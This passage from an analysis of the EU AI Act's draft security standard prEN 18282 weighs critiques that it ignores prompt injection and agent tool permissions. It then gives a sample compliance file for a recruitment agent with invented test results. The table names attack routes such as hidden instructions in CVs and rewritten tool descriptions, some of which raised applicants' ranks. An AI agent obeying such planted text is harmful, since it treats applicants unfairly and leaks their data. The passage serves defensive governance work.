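The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents" (quoted in Nannini and colleagues). Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) developed this criticism in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, published two days before the enquiry on prEN 18282 opened. They object that the Act lists familiar attacks, such as data poisoning, but not prompt injection, and they want the standards to address agents explicitly.

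The draft partly answers the point about prompt injection, since it defines the attack and has a clause on generative models. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* reports that the project contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, but that doesn't show which of them the drafters kept. Nannini and colleagues say that OWASP's Top 10 for agents and Kim and colleagues' survey of attacks appeared too late for the drafting cycle.

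The criticism is stronger on permissions, because prEN 18282 addresses how outsiders steer a model, but none of its headings mentions agents, tools or permissions. Nannini and colleagues defend the lack of a separate category for agents as a deliberate choice to regulate systems rather than architectures. That choice is reasonable for the Act, but a technical standard needs to be specific enough for an engineer to apply, so for agents it needs to cover permissions too.

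Gardhouse and Oueslati also argue that accuracy is a poor measure for tasks without a single correct answer. That is true of ranking applicants, since two good recruiters may disagree. It is less of a problem for API calls, because code can check whether the invitation went to the right person at the right time. On robustness, they fear that too much attention will go to technical redundancy and too little to failures that emerge over long use. No draft standard on robustness appears to be available yet, so the standards do not yet address this concern.

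Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk agent to evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the paper goes too far in claiming that only model providers must address misuse and that agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties.

It may be too late to fix these gaps in the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that delayed AI standards can skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, and that comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six drafts. If prEN 18282 is one of them, as its short timetable suggests, a request in June for a clause on tool permissions would not affect the version that vendors use in 2027.

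### An evidence file for the recruitment agent

According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider's most basic compliance task is to inventory the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The provider can build a one-page summary around that inventory, with references to the full documentation. The example below uses invented test results.

*Recruitment agent 3.2, policy 14. Purpose: rank applicants and invite those whom a recruiter has confirmed. People affected: applicants and interviewers. Approved by the head of security on 10 January 2028.*

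| Tool and service | Permission | Limit enforced in code | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_cv`, employer's document store | Read CVs for the open vacancy | Main model receives extracted fields only | Hidden instructions, false claims |
| `search_applicants`, employer's database | Read applicants for the open vacancy | No contact details or health data returned | Bulk export |
| `find_free_slots`, calendar company | Read free times of panel members | Tool disabled if its description changes | Rewritten description, wrong times |
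| `send_email`, mail provider | Send from one mailbox | Confirmed recipients only, who may read all the data in the message | Data leaks, duplicates |

| Test | Threshold set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks through CVs, calendar entries and tool descriptions: 40 scenarios, 300 attempts each | No applicant's data reaches an unauthorised person | Passed: no leaks, but attacks raised an applicant's rank in 3 scenarios |
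| 3,000 emails with simulated timeouts and repeated deliveries | Fewer than 0.1% duplicates, with 95% confidence | Passed: no duplicates |
| 50 typical requests, 20 runs each | Every run correct | 46 requests passed; recruiters now handle the other 4 themselves |
| Revocation of all tokens at night | Within 1 hour | Passed: 35 minutes |

Accepted risks:

- A false claim in a CV can raise an applicant's rank. Recruiters check every shortlisted CV and a random sample of the others, but they may miss some applicants who lost a place unfairly.
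- An invitation reveals that the applicant made the shortlist. The agent can't invite anyone without revealing this.
- The model's host could change the model without notice. A daily test would detect large changes, but perhaps not small ones.

The vendor repeats the relevant tests after:

- a new model version, tool or service;
- a change to a tool's description, schema or permissions;
- a change to the policy or to the code that enforces it;
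- a serious incident, or a newly published attack that works on similar agents;
- six months without a full test.
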